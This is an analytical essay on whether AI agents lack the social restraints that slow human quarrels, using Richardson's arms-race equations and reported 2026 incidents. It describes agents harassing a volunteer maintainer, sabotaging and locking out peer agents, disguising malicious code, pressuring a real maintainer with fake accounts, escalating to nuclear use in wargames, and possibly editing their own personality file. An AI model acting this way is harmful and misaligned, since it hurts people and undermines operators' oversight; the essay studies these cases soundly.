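# Artificial embarrassment, forgetting and delay as restraints on AI agents

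## What slows a quarrel between people, and what an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can send emails, edit files and publish web pages. Agents now work alongside people and other agents, and some end up in disputes. People in a dispute usually slow down at some point because they feel embarrassed about how they are behaving, forget some of what the other side did, and need time to reply. Nobody designed these restraints, and it is an open question whether agents have anything like them. If they do not, developers might build substitutes, such as a signal that works like guilt, stored memories that fade, a compulsory wait before a message goes out, or a check on the draft.

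### Two colleagues and an email thread

Escalation is a sequence of moves in which each side answers with something more harmful, or harder to undo, than the last. Disagreement alone is not escalation, since people who disagree can also solve the problem, give way or do nothing. Pruitt (2007), in *Social Conflict*, also describes one-sided escalation, as when the chair of a wandering meeting first suggests getting back to the topic, then demands it, and finally pounds on the table. Most cases are two-sided, a pattern Pruitt calls a conflict spiral.

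Suppose Tom emails Dana on Monday morning to say that her figures in their joint report are wrong. Dana answers that Tom sent her the wrong spreadsheet, and copies in two teammates. Tom replies with a list of Dana's earlier mistakes and copies in their manager. Dana then asks the manager to take Tom off the project. An apology after the first message would have settled the matter in a minute, but by the fourth the manager has formed an opinion of both of them that an apology will not remove.

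Embarrassment is the discomfort people feel when others see them break a social norm, or when they imagine being seen. Dana would feel it as she adds her teammates' names and pictures them reading the message. Forgetting would limit Tom, who has to remember Dana's earlier mistakes before he can list them. Most people in his place could recall one or two, without dates. Delay would affect both of them. If Tom has a meeting at ten and cannot answer until noon, he has two hours to calm down. The delay could also help without calming anyone, because it gives Dana time to find the right spreadsheet and say so.

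Email is a poor place for a quarrel, even between people. Raymond Friedman and Steven Currall argued that people who use it to settle disputes risk escalating them beyond repair, in a paper summarised by MIT Sloan Management Review's *Does E-Mail Escalate Conflict?* Email also keeps old mistakes searchable, so Tom may not need to remember them.

### Restraints with and without an enforcer

A social restraint, or social brake, is an informal feature of human life that slows or stops escalation without a rule or an enforcer. Courts and contracts are formal restraints, with written rules and someone who has the authority to enforce them. Formal restraints tend to come late and be expensive. Tom won't sue Dana over a copied-in email, and his employment contract is unlikely to cover it. Most spirals start with small provocations like this, where informal restraints are usually the only ones that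 apply.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, contrasts agents with people. People coordinate with the help of norms, reputation and recourse, which have been refined over a very long time. Agents enter the same situations with no reputation at stake, no colleague who will remember them and no court to turn to, so they lack some formal restraints as well as informal ones.

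An engineered substitute is a designed feature of an agent or its surroundings meant to serve the same purpose as a social restraint. Oddly, many such features are formal by the test above. A program that holds every outgoing email for ten minutes is a rule with an enforcer, even if it has the same effect as Tom's ten o'clock meeting. Because the rule applies to every email, it would delay a warning about a fire as well as an insult, whereas an embarrassed person would easily tell the two apart.

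### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and puts out text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a bare model has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. An agent instead repeats a cycle, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, until it has finished the task or needs a person's input.

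In one example, a user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude reads each photo, works out the amount and the vendor, and files an expense claim through the company's system. The system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't know the cap, so it might stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

Tools are the services the model can use, such as the expense software in this case. To use one, the model writes a request in a set format, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model sees next. A wait or a check would go between the model's request and the software carrying it out.

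A model's context is the text it can see when it chooses its next action. The 2026 *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* holds that everything a language model does depends on its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take in at once. This is a strong claim, since training matters too, but training is normally over before a quarrel starts. An insult affects the next reply only if it is in the context, where it stays word for word, even after a week, unless the software has shortened the history to save room.

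A memory store is a set of files or a database that an agent writes to and reads in later sessions. It can keep an exact record for as long as the disk lasts. An agent without one starts each session with no record of earlier ones. Ordinary human forgetting differs from both because it is gradual and patchy.

A harness is the software around the model that runs its loop, tools and memory. Usage varies, and Anthropic applies the term only to the instructions and guardrails that the model works under. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes a stricter test. A system counts as a harness if it runs a loop of reasoning, action and observation, gives the model tools, manages what enters and leaves the context, and includes at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. The last requirement matters most for restraints because an instruction to be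 courteous works only if the model follows it, whereas a harness that holds messages for ten minutes will hold them whatever the model writes.

An AI agent has an operator, the person or organisation that sets it up, writes its instructions and is responsible for it. The operator may not be watching. One risk of long-running agents, listed by Liu (2026) in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, is that they can keep acting after the operator's intent has changed.

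Now suppose Tom and Dana each have an agent to handle their email. When Dana's message arrives, the harness puts it into the context of Tom's agent, the model writes a reply and a request to send it, and the harness sends the reply. This can all take seconds, and Tom may be asleep when it happens. If the agent has access to the archive, it can list every mistake Dana has made since she joined, with dates.

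### Richardson's model of an arms race

To compare restraints it helps to have a model of what they restrain. The usual one comes from Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war in equations. He had his first paper on the subject printed privately in 1919, and according to MacTutor's *Lewis Fry Richardson* it did not reach a wide public until 1935. The model is a pair of equations:

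dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Richardson used x and y for the armaments of two nations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that they can equally stand for hostility, so here x is Tom's hostility and y is Dana's. The left-hand sides are the rates at which each changes. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other. The coefficients a and b measure what Richardson called fatigue, which lowers a side's hostility faster the more hostile it already is. The constants g and h are standing grievances, which increase hostility even when the other side is doing nothing.

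The quarrel is at rest when both rates are zero. Solving the two equations for that case gives

x₀ = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y₀ = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

Whether the quarrel returns to this point after a disturbance is another matter. Let X and Y be the distances of x and y from their resting values. The grievances cancel, which leaves dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Differentiating the equation for X and then eliminating Y gives

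d²X/dt² + (a + b) dX/dt + (ab − kl) X = 0

A solution of the form e^(λt) must satisfy λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both roots are real, and they have a negative sum, −(a + b), and a product of ab − kl. If ab > kl, both roots are negative and any disturbance dies away. If ab < kl, one root is positive and the disturbance grows. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive the condition the same way.

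Suppose Dana's hostility rises by one unit and stays there. Tom's then settles k/a higher. Each unit of his rise raises hers by l/b, so her original one-unit rise leads to a further rise of kl/ab. If that fraction is below one, each round adds less than the last and the quarrel levels off. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, read this condition as a requirement that self-restraint (ab) outweigh mutual fear (kl).

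In an example where k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1, both sides start at zero hostility. If a = b = 0.6, ab (0.36) is greater than kl (0.25), so the quarrel is stable and hostility settles at 1.1/0.11 = 10. If a = b = 0.4, ab falls to 0.16, which is less than kl, so hostility grows without limit.

| Time | Hostility of each side, a = b = 0.6 | Hostility of each side, a = b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
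| 5 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

At time 5 these look like milder and sharper versions of the same quarrel. Someone who saw only the opening exchanges would have trouble telling which one would keep escalating.

### Where a restraint enters the equations

A social restraint lowers a reaction term, raises a fatigue term, or does both. Embarrassment can do both. It lowers reaction when Dana sends a milder reply than Tom's message provoked her to write, and it raises fatigue when she becomes more reluctant to go further the worse she has already behaved. Forgetting mainly raises fatigue. With no grievance and nothing to react to, Tom's hostility halves every 1.2 units of time at a = 0.6 and every 1.7 units at a = 0.4. A delay that slows reaction and fatigue equally changes the speed of a quarrel but not its stability. To do more than change the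 speed, a delay has to let tempers cool or let new information in.

Lowering the reaction terms works as well as raising fatigue. In the runaway case, cutting k and l from 0.5 to 0.3 brings the resting level back to 10. Only one side has to change. If Tom's reaction alone falls from 0.5 to 0.2, ab (0.16) exceeds kl (0.10), and the quarrel settles with Tom at 10 and Dana at 15. This is encouraging for anyone who can install a restraint on their own agent but can't control the other side's.

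Halving the grievances g and h halves the resting level to 5 in the stable case. In the runaway case it only slows the escalation, because g and h do not appear in the condition ab > kl. Two sides can escalate with no ill will between them if each reacts strongly enough to the other's precautions. Richardson suspected that this was common, and that people often mistake defensiveness for aggression.

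### What the model leaves out

Richardson described the equations as covering "what people would do if they did not stop to think", which excludes a lot. The model does not represent foresight, although someone who foresees the fourth email may decide not to send the second. It also does not represent a talk in which two parties discover that they want compatible things.

The equations also describe hostility as rising and falling smoothly, so they do not include single acts, such as Dana's message to the manager with her request, which she either sends or does not. Much of the case for reviewing drafts rests on stopping one bad act, and we can learn very little about that from a model of smooth change.

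Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even though every pair of them is stable. This happens in the stable example above if a third identical side joins and each side reacts to both of the others. Total reaction is then 1.0 against a fatigue of 0.6, and hostility grows without limit. Agents often work in groups much larger than three. Faria and Martynyuk added a time lag to both the reaction and the fatigue terms and found that too long a lag destabilises even a pair with ab > kl. By their formula, the limit for the original stable pair is about 1.4 units of time.

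The evidence that real arms races follow the equations is thin. Richardson tested them on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and found an excellent fit to a straight line, but he had only four data points. As Smith observes, the same growth could have come from pressures inside each country, with no reaction to the other side. Later statistical work has found only limited support for stable equations of this kind. The model is most useful for working out which quantity a proposed restraint would have to change, and whether a change of a given size could matter. It cannot supply the values of k and a for a pair of colleagues or a pair of agents.

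### The argument for engineered substitutes

The case for building restraints into agents rests on four premises:

1. Informal restraints slow escalation between people.
2. AI agents lack these restraints, or have them only weakly.
3. What a restraint does to a quarrel can be separated from the human feeling that produces it.
4. A designed feature of an agent or its surroundings can do the same thing.

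If all four premises are true, developers and operators can make agents' quarrels less likely to escalate out of control by adding the right features. Any one premise could be false even if the others are true, and they rest on very different kinds of evidence.

The claim about people is plausible, but Tom may hold back because he fears for his job. In that case, a formal restraint holds him back and embarrassment merely accompanies it. Waiting-period laws and platforms that ask users to reconsider a post offer a cleaner test, because they change one thing and leave the rest of people's lives unchanged.

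Some striking cases support the claim about agents. One agent published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, after he rejected its code. In Anthropic's experiments, agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged one another's work in what the company calls a "turf war". But some of the agents later wrote apologies, cleaned up their malicious code and agreed a truce. Nobody had added a brake to the experiment to make them do this, so it may be too strong to say that agents lack brakes.

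Embarrassment's function is harder to separate from the feeling than it looks in Richardson's model. Smith lists several readings of the fatigue coefficient: exhaustion from spending, the speed at which a country adjusts towards the level of arms it wants, or bureaucratic inertia. The equation is the same under each reading, so a harness rule that produced the same coefficient as embarrassment would have the same effect on the quarrel. But that follows from describing a restraint by a single number. Embarrassment also makes people blush and apologise, and the other side reacts to that. A substitute that reproduced only the holding back would leave the other side's reaction coefficient, k or l, unchanged.

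Experiments are needed to determine whether a designed feature can restrain an AI agent as embarrassment, forgetting and delay restrain people. A feature that works in a test may still fail in use, for instance because the agent finds a way around it. Anthropic treats the problem as open and calls for environments that put social pressure on agents, and for social systems redesigned around actors that can copy and improve themselves.

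## Whether AI agents lack these restraints

Anyone who can read an agent's harness can check whether it holds messages before sending them and whether the memory store drops old records. An agent does neither unless a developer has added a wait or a rule for forgetting. Embarrassment is harder to check because it would not show up in a configuration file. The evidence has to come from what agents do in situations where most people would feel embarrassed or guilty enough to stop, and several such situations arose in 2026.

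### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to matplotlib that, by the agent's own measurement, made one operation 36% faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. According to his four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the maintainers want every contribution to have a person behind it who understands the code. He had also written up this task as an exercise for new programmers, which took him longer than making the fix himself would have.

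The agent then searched Shambaugh's record and found that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him. It published a 1,100-word blog post accusing him of hypocrisy, insecurity and prejudice, with some invented details, and posted a link to it under the closed submission. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), written the same day, says all this took two hours. It describes the attack under the heading "Counterattack", lists "Fight back" among the lessons learned, and includes watching whether Shambaugh would double down among the next steps. He instead replied by explaining the project's norms, so this was one-sided escalation of the kind Pruitt describes.

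Shambaugh later pieced together the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where the project reviews its code. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack 8 hours in. Later in the same period it posted an apology, which carries the same date as the attack. In Longterm Wiki's copy of *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), the agent writes that it "crossed a line" and should have asked for clarification. It left the attack online. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and has never explained why.

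Delay or embarrassment might have made a difference here. Forgetting would not have, since the agent had no history with Shambaugh and looked him up. Nothing made it wait between writing the post and publishing it. Embarrassment didn't stop it from seeking an audience, and another of its lessons was that "Public records matter". But angry people write blog posts too, often because they expect readers to agree. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

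### Missing, or instructed away

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on a personal computer. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, and Rathbun's operator released the agent's file after coming forward anonymously. The file's opening lines describe the agent as a "scientific programming God". It also includes the instruction "Don't stand down", followed by one not to let humans or AI bully the agent.

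That looks like a restraint removed by instruction. However, the file also includes "Charm over cruelty", and its "only real rule" begins with not being an asshole. The agent therefore had a general instruction to behave decently and a specific one about what to do when someone pushes it around, and it acted on the specific one. A page of plain English was enough to produce this behaviour, without the elaborate prompts people use to get round safety training. The page also included harmless advice, such as to be brief, be funny and read the documentation before asking for help.

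It isn't clear who wrote "Don't stand down". OpenClaw's default file includes text encouraging the agent to edit it, and the operator told Shambaugh that they did not know when that line was added. The agent may have added it, perhaps after spending time on Moltbook, a social network for agents. If so, the agent weakened its own restraint, and the case would not fit neatly into either "missing" or "instructed away".

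The operator had personally removed another safeguard. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". Checking with somebody before replying is a restraint of sorts, even for an agent that feels nothing, but the operator had told this one not to check.

The agent may also not have acted alone. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. As evidence of autonomy, he cites the round-the-clock activity, two posts of about a thousand words in quick succession, and a prose style quite unlike the operator's. But the operator is anonymous, could have sent messages at any time, and has released no logs. The operator's statement doesn't settle the question. In it, the operator denies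 having told the agent to attack, then writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably leaving out a "not".

Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the incident looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unaided, but noted that it is easy to prompt one to behave this way. Gizmodo was sceptical of the agent's apparent anger, because its other posts read as if someone had told it to blog about every bug fix as a personal discovery. The operator did tell it to blog frequently. This is a good reason not to credit the agent with feelings, but it has little bearing on restraint, because nothing stopped the post from being published, whatever produced the draft.

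The apology is weaker evidence of a working conscience than it first appears. After the agent reported the bad reception, the operator told it "you should act more professional". The apology also gives nearly the same reasons as Shambaugh's earlier reply, which had mentioned trust, the health of the community and the burden of reviewing code. The agent could apply the norm once other people had raised it, but nothing suggests that it would have done so unprompted.

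If Shambaugh's odds are right, there is a one in four chance that the lack of restraint in this case was a person's, which would make the case weak evidence about agents. Even if the agent acted alone, it or someone else had set it up to be combative. A fairer test would use agents with ordinary tasks and no combative personality.

### Three agents and one server

Anthropic ran something close to that in experiments it published in August 2026. In each run, it started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and asked each to rewrite a program on a shared fourth machine in a different programming language. Only one agent could succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic let each run last four hours and did 120 runs per model.

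Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and turned to sabotage. The agents shut down one another's programs, planted malicious code, disguised some of it as another agent's work, and locked one another out of the server. Their operators had asked only for ordinary engineering work, but the instructions conflicted, and the hostility grew out of that conflict.

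Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed to one. The fourth kind covered runs that never settled.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens still unsettled after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
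| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, with some lockouts that the agents later reversed |
| Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of runs, some of them after a lockout |

In the successful runs the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. Besides cleaning up and apologising, they left notes explaining the conflict and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote: "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." (A daemon is a program that runs in the background.)

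This is good evidence against the claim that agents lack restraints. The change from mostly force or deadlock to 98% truce is very large, and it happened between models of the same family. But the 98% measures how runs ended, not how bad they got first. Suppose Tom persuades the manager to remove Dana from the project, then changes his mind and gets her reinstated. The quarrel has ended in a truce, but few people would call Tom restrained. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and that more capable agents can take forceful action sooner.

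The agents also had a reason to make peace whether or not they minded having behaved badly, since a war over the server stops everyone from finishing. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that seemed neutral but that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The losers then conceded gracefully. Their operators might have objected, since those agents had given up the task in a deal that no person had approved.

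All three agents in each run were also copies of one model, which probably makes it easier for them to agree on terms. Three agents from different companies might find a truce much harder to reach. But copies don't always cooperate. In another of Anthropic's experiments, copies played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, and they all betrayed one another at the same moment.

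Training can also weaken restraint. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a simulated business competition in which Claude agents lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic traced this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When it left that material out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared. As in the matplotlib case, teaching a model not to let others push it around can also teach it to push others around, but here the teaching happens during training, so the operator would have no file that shows it.

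### Simulated crises

Wargames involve longer conflicts with higher stakes, though the conflicts are simulated. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that all five escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly and without warning. Peaceful actions were still more common than hostile ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. Some of the games led to arms races like those Richardson described.

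Those models are now outdated, but Fujimoto and Benz add that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 2025 across twelve newer ones, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk. However, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the prompts reduced escalation in a wargame.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides moved at once. Before moving, each model had to assess the situation and its own biases, predict the other side's move, and announce an intention, which it did not have to follow. It then chose from about thirty actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of these actions, without numbers,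 so they had to judge which were more extreme.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game, by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

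In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return to the starting position, in about 7% of choices. The models sometimes reduced the violence, so in Richardson's terms they had some fatigue, but they never made a concession that might have lowered the other side's hostility.

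Payne's games also bear on two of the restraints, forgetting and delay. The simulation gave each model a memory in which most of the opponent's past actions faded, although major betrayals did not. This wasn't enough to prevent severe escalation, but it may have reduced it, since Payne did not run the same games with a perfect memory for comparison. Time had a more visible effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference but are unlikely to explain all of it.

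In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained. Its opponents learned that it would not hit back, escalated, and beat it every time. Richardson's equations, in which a quarrel can settle even if only one side reacts less, have no term for an opponent that becomes more aggressive because it expects no reply. Someone who installs a restraint on their own agent would want to know whether its likely opponents would calm down in response or exploit it.

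Some of this may be playing to win rather than a lack of restraint. Every game produced a winner, and Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Launching missiles in a board game doesn't reveal much about a person's character. But the leader who wasn't described as unpredictable also refused to concede. Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave a US–China crisis to both language models and national security experts and found the models significantly more aggressive.

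Models seem to give milder advice when asked about a single decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 escalation scenarios in which real countries were the decision-makers. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM). Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual use most often, at 1.9%, but it also chose not to escalate at all more often than any other model.

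These rates can't be compared directly with Payne's, which are per game, because a game contains many decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, independently of the others, would use them at least once in about 26% of games (1 − 0.981¹⁶). In Payne's study, Gemini did so in 79% of its games. The two studies used different versions of Gemini and different scenarios, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if the exchange itself drives escalation.

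Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A restraint that holds on most runs might be good enough for an adviser whose answers a person reads. It is much less reassuring in an agent that faces the same provocation hundreds of times, because the harm comes from the runs where the restraint fails.

### When the target is a real person

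Mythos 5 made peace in 98% of Anthropic's runs, but it treated a stranger very differently in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was running cybersecurity tests on it with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The agent in the matplotlib case had also pressured a volunteer to accept its code. Anderson adds that copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs and used accounts that other copies had created. The institute says that no harm resulted.

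The institute replayed the scenario to test whether the model had attacked only because it took the scenario for an exercise, and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower how often it attacked. Yet when the institute asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

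Learning that a victim is real triggers guilt in most people, but reading that the target was real made no measurable difference to what Mythos 5 did. The model may not have believed the statement, which could itself have been part of an exercise. That would only partly excuse it, because someone who is unsure whether a target is real still has a strong reason to hold back.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were in a test. They may be more restrained or better at recognizing tests, and we can't tell which from the attack rate alone.

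### Two readings of the evidence

These cases could mean that agents lack the restraints, or that they know the norms behind them but do not act on those norms unless prompted. Anthropic favours the second view. It writes that its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own motives and that agreement isn't proof, but lack "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". Although that passage is about whom to believe, not whom to attack, Anthropic then applies the same idea to social life in general. It says language models have inherited the content of human norms without necessarily inheriting the disposition that those norms produced in people.

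There is little doubt that these agents know the relevant norms. The right ones appear in Rathbun's apology and in the notes that the Opus 4.8 agents left on the server, and Mythos 5 could say that the attack was harmful. Sceptics could rightly point out that a model can easily write an apology because the internet is full of them, but this only shows that a model can state a norm without giving it any weight in its decisions, which is the second reading.

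This could happen because, in the middle of a task, a model's context consists mostly of the instruction, the obstacle, and the results of the last few attempts. If the model is asked in a separate conversation whether the attack is harmful, its answer is not in the context when the agent acts. People absorbed in an argument can also lose sight of a norm, but embarrassment tends to interrupt them without anyone having to raise the question.

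Having the harness put the right question to the agent at the right moment may not be enough, because in several cases the model had already raised the relevant concern itself. On Anthropic's server, a Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access, noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and began its next sentence with "But". One of Payne's Claude players wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Another described the crisis as an extremely dangerous spiral and then launched a wide nuclear campaign. In a third game, Claude recognised a spiral and did pull back, so noticing the risk sometimes does change what the model does.

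So "without prompting" is a little too hopeful, because Payne's simulation did prompt the models to examine themselves on every turn. The prompts covered their forecasts and biases but not whether they should be doing the task at all, so a more pointed question might still work. The examples show that a model can write down a reason to stop and still carry on when the task favors continuing, so a substitute that only supplies the reason may not be enough.

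Embarrassment works only if the audience disapproves, and other agents can also encourage misconduct. Anderson describes a test in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and shared their methods on a hidden message board. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. These agents had reduced safeguards, and those that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. The incident is still evidence of social sensitivity, though of an odd sort, since the agent considered its peers' conduct and took it as a reason to carry on.

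The strongest argument against the premise is that newer models have improved. If restraint can go from rare to nearly universal within one model family, its absence in early 2026 may have been temporary, and engineered substitutes may be solving a problem that has already passed. All three of Payne's models have since been superseded, as have the Claude models that did worst on Anthropic's server. But Mythos 5 produced both the best result in one experiment and one of the worst incidents of the year. On the server, it faced equals who could retaliate, and the fight was stopping it from finishing. In the incident, the maintainer could do little to it, and pressure might have got the job done. A model can therefore be very good at ending fights that hinder it and still lack whatever stops people from starting fights when they have little to lose.

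The premise therefore holds for delay and forgetting in an unmodified agent, but only partly for embarrassment. Agents have something that restrains them in some of the same ways, though its effect depends heavily on their instructions, their training and who they are dealing with. How much weaker it is than human embarrassment is mostly guesswork, because almost none of these experiments included people. Anthropic's experiment would be easy to repeat with three human engineers on one server, each told to use a different language. The engineers might well sabotage one another too, but at least one would probably message the others before doing so.

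## Embarrassment: what it does and what could take its place

Embarrassment can slow a quarrel by holding people back beforehand and by making others more forgiving afterwards. If Dana copies in her teammates anyway and later regrets it, she may blush when she next meets Tom, and he may forgive her sooner because she blushed.

### Embarrassment, shame, guilt and reputation

According to Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt*, people who feel guilty usually point to particular things they did, whereas shame and embarrassment are about the self. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, give the example of a person who feels guilty for telling a lie and ashamed of being a liar. They add that guilt moves people to repair the damage, while shame moves them to hide.

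Embarrassment is usually milder than shame, and Dana could feel it over a typo without feeling guilty. Fear for one's reputation is less a feeling than an expectation that other people will treat you worse, and someone with no shame at all can have it.

Suppose Tom could send Dana an insult that nobody else would ever see. Guilt might still stop him. Fear for his reputation would not, unless he worried about what Dana would think of him, and embarrassment would depend on whether he imagined somebody watching. Anyone building a substitute for embarrassment therefore has to decide whether it should respond to harm or to being seen.

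The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in 1956 that embarrassment arises when something discredits the self a person presents to others. People avoid situations where this might happen, so the prospect of embarrassment restrains them. Goffman also noticed that someone who is visibly flustered at least shows that they care. The psychologists Dacher Keltner and Brenda Buswell developed this point in 1997, arguing that embarrassment has a recognisable display, in which people look away and try to suppress a smile, and that the display appeases others after a lapse.

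### A guilt value that takes weapons away

Engineers tried artificial guilt in robots before they could try it in language models. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a prototype that uses guilt to change a robot's behaviour while it operates, with the battlefield as the example. Arkin had also considered remorse, compassion and shame. According to *guilty robots make it into nyt* (Wallach and Allen, 2009), he chose guilt because it can condemn a specific behaviour and lead to constructive change.

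The robot estimates how much damage a weapon will do, fires, and then assesses the damage. Barker, in *Robotic Guilt*, explains that guilt depends on the gap between the two, and that the robot stops using the weapon once its guilt reaches a threshold. A simple way to write this is

G → G + max(0, D − E)

where G is guilt, D the actual damage and E the expected damage. Each weapon has its own threshold, and the robot can use it only while G is below that. Arkin and Ulam's version is more elaborate, since it takes its guilt calculation from a psychological model of guilt in people.

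This example run uses invented numbers. The robot loses its bomb when its guilt reaches 3, its missile at 6 and its gun at 10.

| Strike | Weapon | Expected damage | Actual damage | Guilt afterwards | Weapons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bomb | 2 | 4 | 2 | Bomb, missile, gun |
| 2 | Bomb | 2 | 5 | 5 | Missile, gun |
| 3 | Missile | 1 | 3 | 7 | Gun |
| 4 | Gun | 0 | 3 | 10 | None |

The robot switches to less destructive weapons and then stops fighting, as Arkin intended. The software removes the option to keep fighting, so the robot needs no inclination to stop, and in Richardson's terms this is fatigue.

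But the rule adds guilt only when the damage exceeds what the robot expected. If the robot had expected 5 units of damage every time, its guilt would have stayed at zero and it would still have its bomb. Another part of the larger ethical architecture may catch this, but on its own the adaptor's rule lets a robot avoid guilt by forecasting high damage. The rule also does nothing to restrain the first strike. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* describes the aim as making a guilt-inducing event less likely to recur, and reports results only from simulation.

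Under the same rule, with permissions in place of weapons, Tom's email agent would first lose the ability to publish, then to copy people in, then to reply at all. This would be easy to build into a harness, but it would not have stopped the attack on Scott Shambaugh, because the agent's guilt would have been zero when it published. Its guilt might not have risen afterwards either, because an attack is meant to do damage and the damage might not have exceeded the forecast.

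An email agent would find it harder to measure the damage it causes than a battlefield robot, which can roughly count destroyed buildings. The agent would mostly have to rely on people telling it that they are upset, and someone who wants to disable it could claim to be upset even if they aren't.

### Why one-sided guilt loses

Researchers can study that kind of exploitation with evolutionary game theory, in which simulated players repeat a game and copy whoever is doing well, to see which behaviours spread. Cimpeanu and colleagues use the repeated prisoner's dilemma and give each player a guilt counter that starts at zero and rises by one with each offence. When the counter reaches the player's threshold, the player must lower it by apologising or punishing itself, which reduces its score by a fixed amount per offence. An infinite threshold represents a player that never feels guilt, while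 a player with a threshold of zero loses points after every offence and may also switch to cooperating.

In one version, two players who cooperate get 1 point each and two who defect get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Suppose a game lasts ten rounds, both players start by defecting, and a player who feels guilty loses 1 point per offence. A "careful" player feels guilty only towards a partner who has done nothing wrong or who also feels guilty, and loses another 0.1 points per offence for checking this. An "unconditional" player feels guilty whatever the partner is like.

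| Player | Partner | Player's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, then cooperates | Defector without guilt | −10 | 18 |
| Careful, then cooperates | Defector without guilt | −1 | 0 |
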